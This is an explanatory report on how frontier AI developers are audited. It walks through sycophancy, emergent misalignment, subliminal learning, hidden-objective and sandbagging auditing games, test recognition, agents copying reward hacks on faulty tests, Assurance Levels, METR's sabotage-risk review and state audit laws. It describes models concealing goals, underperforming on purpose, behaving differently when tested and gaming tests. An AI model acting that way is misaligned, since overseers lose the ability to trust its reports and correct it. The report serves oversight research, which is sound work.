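A governance audit in March 2025 could have found that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. An auditor would have found this gap by asking which release test covered each aim in the Model Spec, as Zietsman's adaptation of aviation traceability would require.

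The auditor could also have asked what OpenAI does when testers' judgments conflict with A/B test results. OpenAI had not formally made this kind of behaviour a reason to block a launch, so it had no set way to weigh the testers' doubts against those results. The managers who approved the update may not have broken any rule. Under the verification control in ISO/IEC 42001, a company can choose its own release criteria, so an auditor could have recorded a conformity.

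A more technical reviewer might have noticed that the A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update used the same kind of rating as a reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved. For a similar reason, EASA wants training and test data to be independent.

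The auditor could not have learned from any of this that the update would flatter people. That depended on how the new signal interacted with the others during training, and nobody could have worked it out from the procedures or the finished model's weights. To find out, somebody had to question the model with flattery in mind and then decide how much was too much. An auditor could have told OpenAI to run such a test but could not have predicted the result.

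### Change control for a model

Change control is the procedure by which an organisation records, assesses and approves a change before making it. With ordinary software, engineers can limit the assessment. If a programmer changes how a bank's app displays dates, colleagues can list the functions that use the new code and retest only those. But training a language model with a new reward signal can alter any of its weights, and the same weights produce its jokes, code and medical advice. The developer therefore cannot say in advance which behaviour will stay the same, so the safe course is to repeat every test.

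Testing each change separately can also miss small effects that add up. If a model gives flattering answers to 10% of test prompts and three changes each add two percentage points, a test with 1,000 prompts per version could easily miss the effect of any one change, because the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 2.6 points. The same test would almost certainly detect the six-point increase in the combined model. Separate tests are even less informative if the changes reinforce one another. A developer can't test every combination either, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways and each combination needs its own training run.

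Testing matters most for the combination of changes that users will receive. An auditor can check that the developer recorded every change to the data, the reward signals and the system prompt, and that it ran the full set of tests on the exact version it released. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but its tests did not include one for sycophancy, so they could not reveal the problem.

The auditor should also check whether the developer can undo a change. OpenAI had kept the old version and restored it in about a day, so this control worked. A developer that distributes weights as a download can't withdraw them in the same way, because people can keep using the copies they have. The auditor should also look at emergency changes, such as new instructions in a system prompt, because they too alter a model's behaviour and engineers have little time to test them.

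Many change procedures apply more scrutiny to large changes than to small ones. OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. It has since concluded that no launch is small, which makes sense because a modest shift in rewards can affect every conversation.

### Emergent misalignment: reviewing the purpose of training

OpenAI had a written aim that a test could have covered, but other trained properties have surprised the researchers who produced them. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw. None of the examples labelled the code as insecure.

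The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that 20% of its answers to a selection of questions were malicious, and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Models the team trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

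One control for fine-tuning is a review of its purpose. A security company might have a good reason to train a model on flawed code, for example to produce exercises for students. An auditor would find an approved purpose, data that fits it and a test showing that the model performs the task. None of this would give anyone a reason to test the model on unrelated questions, such as one about boredom.

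Later studies confirm the effect but differ on how common it is. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice and got malicious answers 40% of the time. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also reports the effect after reinforcement learning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports some misalignment even after training on people's most upvoted answers to chemistry questions, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

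However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, because alignment fell in all four model families in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), and the two open ones were also above 200 billion.

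Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment tends to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. A developer can use this finding only if it saves intermediate versions of the model and tests them on more than the task.

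Repairs to a misaligned model are harder to verify. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code, trained it on 120 examples of secure code, and measured no remaining misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no malicious answers to the usual test questions, but when they changed the setting of a user's complaint about boredom from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were malicious.

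In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. These models could also pass the standard questions, but still misbehaved when asked to answer in a code format. OpenAI used a different repair, so the two results do not conflict. After a model passes a retest, an auditor should still check whether any of the prompts resembled the data that caused the fault.

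### Subliminal learning: reviewing the data

A competent programmer who read the 6,000 examples would have seen the security flaws, so a careful review of the data might have raised questions that a review of the purpose did not. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which reading the data does not help.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. Sometimes, when asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

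An auditor reviewing this data would approve it, because every entry is a number and an automatic filter has checked all of them instead of a sample. A fondness for cats is harmless, but according to Schreiber and Goldstein, Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can also spread when one model learns from another's output.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a matrix of original weights *W*₀ and trains a small addition to it:

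*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here α sets the strength of the addition. *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension *r*, called the rank, limits what the model can learn. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In one test at rank 32, 50% of the students' answers mentioned wolves, compared with 9% before training. The effect shrank at much lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies.

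Lists of numbers probably pose little risk to a developer that fine-tunes all of a model's weights, but the experiment still shows that reading data is not always enough to check it when another model produced it. The control on data provenance in ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful here than a check of content. If the provenance record names the model that generated the data, an auditor can ask which tests that model passed. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution by adding answers written by people, so that subliminal learning could not explain their results.

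### A hidden objective: reviewing documents and testing output

In 2025, Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective was to exploit systematic errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score answers in reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, and their success depended on how much of the model and its training they could see. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

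A real company's documents would describe the objective that the developer meant to give the model. Even if they were complete and honest, they could omit an objective that nobody knew about. Testing the output would not necessarily reveal it either, since adversarial tests that used only the rebuilt model's ordinary inputs and outputs did not reveal its objective. This supports grading audits by how much access the auditors have, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

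One model is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model without knowing what to look for. It could submit ten guesses, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger investigator would probably do better. But ten guesses is generous, and a real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find.

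In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave auditors five models, some of which concealed their abilities during tests. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two when the rules let them train the models. Other specialists had built the models to mislead the auditors, so the result illustrates the risk of deliberate concealment but does not measure how often ordinary audits fail.

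### Recognising a test: relying on the results

A model that behaves differently during tests can invalidate their results even if nobody trained it to deceive. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of earlier interactions came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that tests and real use also produced distinguishable internal states in all six models it examined.

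Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often models notice one unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The real interactions in the study came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

An auditor's problem is inferring from test results how a model behaves in real use. The limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* successes assumes that the model treats a test request like any other. If it does not, another million test requests only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Investigators could look for that software because engineers had written it, but an auditor cannot search a model's weights for a similar instruction. Li and colleagues recommend that developers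 report how recognisable a test is alongside its result, and an auditor can at least check whether they do.

### Cheating among agents: approval before release

Developers usually test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

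About 80% of the agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows how often that model cheated in different situations.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Teammates' record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer almost always rejected | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |
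| New problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% |

The control here is approval before release. A developer could test this model alone, measure a cheating rate of 7% and approve the release because the limit is 10%. An auditor could later compare hashes and confirm that customers are using the approved weights. The approval would be valid but a poor guide to what a team of these agents does after one member has cheated successfully.

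Part of the difference is explained by one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and were not given it. The company that deploys the agents usually writes such instructions, so the developer may never see them. Finding the problem is therefore partly a job for an application audit.

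Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Cheating did not always persist, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating rate of gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58% after one accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking probably depends on the task. Every problem in Vaid's experiments had the same kind of fault, and in most of them the first cheat was planted, so the results show how easily cheating can spread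 but not how often it starts in the teams companies actually use.

### Can better procedures require the right tests?

A defender of procedural audits can reply that all these findings suggest tests, and that a good procedure would require them.

| Problem | What a procedure could require | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery after an update | A sycophancy test with a limit, before every release | Whether the limit is right |
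| Emergent misalignment | Questions on unrelated subjects during fine-tuning, some of them phrased like the training data | Which other cues trigger misbehaviour |
| Subliminal learning | The name and test results of any model that generated training data | Traits that nobody tested in that model |
| Hidden objectives | An open-ended investigation with access to weights and training data | Objectives the investigators miss |
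| Recognised tests | A measure of how recognisable each test is | Whether the model acts on what it recognises |
| Cheating among agents | Tests in which agents see one another's work | Behaviour in other kinds of team |

The reply is right about properties that researchers already know about. OpenAI began to add sycophancy tests within days of withdrawing its update. An auditor can also check how quickly a developer learns from other people's discoveries. The auditor could list the past year's important findings, see whether somebody at the company decided within a fixed time whether to test for each one, and read the reasons for any refusals. A developer that had not decided whether to test for emergent misalignment a year after it was discovered would have a weak process, even if the developer were certified.

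More tests also produce more false alarms. If a developer tests 200 properties and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten tests will fail even when nothing is wrong. Employees who routinely dismiss ten false warnings before a release may also dismiss a real one. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms, but the developer then needs larger samples to detect the same faults.

When nobody knows which property to test for, a procedure can only require people to search for problems. The GPT-4o case gives this approach some support, because expert testers noticed that something was off without having a test for sycophancy. A rule that delays a release until somebody has investigated such doubts would have given OpenAI time to look further, but its staff might still have concluded that the problem was only tone.

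Trial releases can miss faults that users enjoy, because people rarely object to them. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users liked the flattering model. Bank supervisors see the same weakness in user complaints.

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment suggests a method that depends less on asking the right question. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that increased when fine-tuning on wrong answers in various fields made the model misaligned. They propose monitoring such patterns during training as an early warning. But they found this pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a different kind of fault may not activate it.

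A developer can also measure how well its auditors search by planting faults for them to find. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work and used them in a blind test of its own alignment audits. If auditors find six of ten planted faults and also three real ones, a simple estimate of the total number of real faults is 3/0.6 = 5, which would leave two undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Another limit is that people can plant only the faults they have thought of, and before Betley's experiment few would have thought that learning to write insecure code could lead a model to give malicious advice about boredom.

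## A 2026 proposal for auditing the whole company: AI Assurance Levels

The teams looking for a hidden objective in a model did better when they could see more of the model and its training. Most outside evaluators of commercial models see little more than a paying customer does. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose that developers open their systems, records and offices to independent auditors. Each audit report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditor examined and how much they took on trust.

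The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Some of their employers would benefit if audits became common. Three authors work for METR, which reviews developers' risk reports, and two work for AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs a research institute called AVERI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that the institute plans pilot audits but does not intend to become the auditor itself.

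### Claims, standards and four kinds of risk

The proposal applies to developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best ones. It deals mainly with companies that keep their model weights private.

Auditors of such a company verify its claims about safety and security, for example that it tested every model before release, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification alone would be of little use if the company claimed only that it had thought about safety before a launch. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

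Auditors would cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and weapons development. Unintended behaviour includes accidents such as an agent deleting important files. Information security covers theft of weights or customer data. The fourth category, "emergent social phenomena", includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. The GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users would probably belong in this category too.

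The paper checks the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars, or did not cause very significant harm. It deliberately leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

### Why the company and not the model

The authors want to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads people to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose auditors establish that a developer's public chatbot refuses nearly all dangerous requests. The finding could be true and still mislead in several ways:

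- The developer's engineers may use an internal version that has no filters and can change the company's code.
- A week after the audit, the developer may relax a filter or let the chatbot run programs.
- A user may divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations.
- Thieves may copy the weights from a poorly protected research server and run the model without the safeguards.

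Brundage has since made the same case for examining organisations on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. The three-layered proposal of 2023 does not cover hardware separately, but hardware can reveal models that the company did not mention. If a data centre's logs show 75 million chip-hours of work, and the company's declared training runs and services account for only 60 million, the auditor can ask what the other 15 million were used for.

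Governance records help the auditor decide how far to trust everything else. They can show, for example, who wrote a risk assessment and under what incentives.

### The four levels

A level describes how sure the auditor is, so a company with a high level is not necessarily safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
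|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its interface, in several versions; some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements about its training and procedures | Now |
| 2 Moderate | Months | Some inner workings of the main systems, samples of logs, safety documents, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
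| 3 High | Several years | All models with their weights, training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way of cheating or of breaking well-studied encryption | Perhaps late 2027 |

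The authors assumed large investments soon after January 2026 when they set the dates for levels 3 and 4. At the time, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before its own staff may use it. At level 1, the auditor reads the procedure, interviews key staff and runs tests on one model. The auditor can then report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that this model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If staff ignore the procedure for other models, the auditor will probably not find out.

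At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares the decision records with what staff say in interviews. This can expose carelessness, or a company that reported only its best results, but not a model that the company kept secret. At level 3, the auditor follows major training runs as they happen and accounts for the computing power, so a large model would be hard to hide.

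Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several audit teams work independently, engineers take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and employees can earn a reward for reporting undeclared computing. The level's intended uses include verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The division between levels 2 and 3 roughly follows the distinction in financial auditing between finding mistakes and finding fraud. The proposal compares level 2 to the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors give. It acknowledges that a level 1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but still recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

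Each level combines several conditions that can vary separately, including time, access, scope and the auditor's independence. A team that spends three weeks with very deep access to one system would meet some conditions of level 3 and fail some of level 2. The proposal describes its levels as preliminary sketches. Until someone specifies how to grade mixed cases, two auditors could assign different levels to the same work.

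### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a system inputs and study its outputs. The tester who counted refusals in earlier examples needed only this kind of access.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system arrives at an output. The auditor might read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, or see the probability of each possible next word. If a model refuses a particular dangerous request 99.9% of the time, an auditor who sends it 100 times has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing only refusals. An auditor who can read the probabilities may see after one attempt that about one answer in 1,000 would begin differently, but somebody would still have to read such an answer to know whether it is harmful.

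With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's weights, its architecture and all its internal activity. The auditor needs this access to look for the internal pattern that OpenAI's researchers linked to emergent misalignment.

Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. In the earlier home address example, the auditor could search the training data for the address. This access also covers special versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. If the ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, a tester cannot tell whether it is able to. The tester can find out by asking the helpful-only version.

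White-box access includes black-box and grey-box access, but outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor might receive the model's weights without any documents about how the developer trained it. The labels also overlap. The paper specifies black-box access for level 1 but adds chains of thought and word probabilities, which it elsewhere classifies as grey-box. Readers of an audit report should therefore look for the list of what the auditor received.

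### How findings expire

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. A finding about refusals might apply only to a named version of a model, with certain filters on, in the chat window but not in the programming tool. If a condition changes significantly, the finding is flagged or drops to a lower level until an auditor reviews it again. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, does not lapse when the developer releases a new model.

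The timing of each check depends on how fast its subject changes. Committees, safety culture and incident procedures change slowly, so a thorough audit once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident triggers its own review. Filters, settings and the model's behaviour can change at any time, so software has to monitor them continuously.

Suppose an auditor's program sends a model 500 dangerous requests every day, drawn at random from a large private collection. The model normally answers 1% of them, or five a day, and the program raises an alarm if it answers 12 or more in a day. Chance alone will cause about two false alarms a year. If an update raises the share answered to 3%, the program has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. If the share rises only to 1.5%, the chance is about 8% a day, so the alarm would take almost two weeks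 on average.

Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide how large a change matters, and the proposal acknowledges that there is no consensus on this. The choice of what to monitor is just as important, since a program that sent only dangerous requests would have missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

According to the 2026 proposal, METR's work for Anthropic in 2025 was among the first audits at level 1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had examined the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Their argument covered nine ways a model might cause such harm, for example by poisoning the training data of future models or weakening safety research. It also rested on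 three general claims about Claude Opus 4.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates 16 claims on the quality of the analysis, the information provided and METR's agreement. METR agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It rated none of its objections serious enough to overturn the main conclusion.

| General claim about Claude Opus 4 | METR's view | A doubt the reviewers raised |
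|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Agreed | With very expensive support software, it might reliably do hour-long programming tasks |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | It might conceal a simple bad motive without ever putting it into words |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations | Mostly agreed | It might recognise tests, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence |

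The review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator that had tested an early version of the model.

The reviewers also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Such a penalty could teach a model to deceive without writing about it. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

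The reviewers did this without running any new tests on the model. They asked a question whose answer mattered to the argument, and then what that answer was based on. An auditor who only checked that the company had completed the checklist would have recorded a false assurance.

Much remained unverified, however. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates were part of the case that Opus 4's abilities had not increased dramatically.

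The public cannot read the checklist answers. But the reviewers compared the full report with the public version and judged the redactions reasonable and clearly marked. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read the review before publication, and according to METR, Anthropic changed nothing. The final review lists three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

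METR agreed partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The reviewers thought the model might have hidden a bad motive, but found this less worrying because it could do little to act on one. That reasoning no longer holds when a model can carry out long tasks reliably, and they recommended that Anthropic develop harder tests for such models.

Later reviews include a simple form of expiry. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and promised an update if changes to the public version affected its opinion. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research.

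### Outside assessment in late 2026

Other companies have begun to grant similar access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This looks like a step from level 1 towards level 2. In October 2026, METR ran a hands-on test of OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps.

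*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that there is still no accepted standard for a rigorous audit. Safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, according to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Outside pressure is growing, since three US states have laid a legal foundation for third-party audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). AI companies have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

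The table sets these developments beside the paper's own comparison of current practice with its aims.

| | Practice in January 2026 | Aim | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports with justified redactions | Detailed published reviews by METR |
| Access | Mostly what the public gets | Comparable to that of trusted engineers | Internal models and raw reasoning from four companies |
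| Rigour | A fraction of the best internal teams' effort | At least that of other safety-critical fields | No agreed definition of a rigorous audit |
| Standardisation | Emerging norms, individually negotiated contracts | Clear professional norms | Still unsettled |
| Monitoring | One-off snapshots | Continuous, with automatic downgrades | Some reviews updated when a company revises its report |
| Scope | Mainly what models can do | The whole organisation | Internal use and monitoring included in METR's pilot |
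| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | All frontier developers | First state laws and a joint commitment |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill | Access and income secure whatever they find | Companies still choose their assessors |
| Maturity | A few specialised groups and government agencies | Many public and private auditors who coordinate | Experts still scarce |

Evaluators' access has improved most, and their independence has changed least. Relying on a company's permission for access makes an evaluator less independent, because the company can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. METR acknowledges on its website that companies in its pilots also provide it with model access and tokens for its research.

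### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer can afford this, but a start-up might give up a product rather than pay. A developer that pays for audits while its competitors do not is also at a disadvantage.

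Audits could also save customers some money, since banks and other companies would no longer each have to investigate how a developer trained the same model.

Developers have good reasons to protect weights, training methods and details of weaknesses. Auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, and a lead auditor can divide the most sensitive information among several people. The auditors also have to keep their test questions secret from the company. Researchers have built computing environments that protect both sides' secrets, but have tried them only on small models outside commercial use.

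Redaction is harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers, with the right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving such a right already defeats the effort to ensure safety. METR's practice suggests a compromise in which an outsider reads the full and redacted versions and reports publicly whether the missing passages matter, though this works only if readers trust the outsider.

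Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. METR's experience partly supports this. Its most important correction came from follow-up questions to the company, and having only one employee interview left one of the largest gaps.

Few people can ask such questions. The paper estimates the specialised workforce at a few hundred. But if a level 2 audit occupied ten people for four months, 300 people could complete 90 audits a year, far more than there are leading developers. The shortage is probably in particular skills. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role. A team with nobody who has trained a large model might not have thought to ask about pressure on the chain of thought. The paper suggests that lead auditors hire specialists for parts of the work and that academic researchers train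 as auditors.

### Weak tests and newer models

More access does not make a weak test better. At level 3, an auditor could establish almost beyond doubt that Developer B ran its easy refusal test exactly as described. It would help that the proposal lets auditors choose their own tests and criteria, because the auditor could then use Developer A's harder requests. But the proposal acknowledges that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria in enough detail.

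The models also make measurement harder. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously and reason for longer. Older models' chains of thought sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is not visible in newer models. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 rely partly on chains of thought, so the same access may give them less information about each new model.

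Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations do not help auditors anticipate problems that have not happened yet. An auditor could use real conversations to check whether test results hold in practice, and use tests to look for rare dangers. But neither method would reliably reveal a model that behaves badly only in a rare situation nobody has tested.

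Auditors also have to keep pace with releases. By the time METR published its review of Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had defined in advance which future models its argument would cover, and METR agreed that the risk from models within those limits was also low. This saves time when new models resemble old ones, but not for the models that differ most, which are most in need of a new audit.

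If a level 2 audit takes four months and a developer releases a major model every three, an auditor who starts at each release will finish after the next model is out. The auditor can examine the parts of the company that change more slowly in advance, such as its release rules and incident records, and keep a set of private tests ready for the new model. Evaluators who already work inside the company could begin while the model is still in training, but they would then have to criticise their colleagues.

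## Audit duties in US state laws and the White House accord

Until now, developers have chosen what outside auditors could see. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year and hand over the materials needed for the audit. California and Virginia have passed laws about who may do such work. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising to bring in outside auditors.

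### The developers Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York had already imposed safety and transparency duties on large developers, and Illinois was the first state to add a yearly audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

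6 × weights × tokens

so a model with one trillion weights reaches the limit after about 17 trillion tokens of training text. Only a handful of models exceed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that a developer need not be based in Illinois, as long as people there can use its models.

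The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue would have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but would not need an auditor.

The 10²⁶ limit includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the same model. The law does not mention computing used for a different model whose outputs served as training data. A developer could therefore distil a frontier model into one that takes less computing to train, and the new model could fall outside the law even if it had far more users.

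The duties begin in stages, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the text of the law explain.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect. Large developers file a disclosure statement with the state, and whistleblowers gain protection |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
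| 1 January 2029 | The state publishes its first yearly report on incidents, with any changes to the law it recommends |

### What the Illinois auditor checks, sees and publishes

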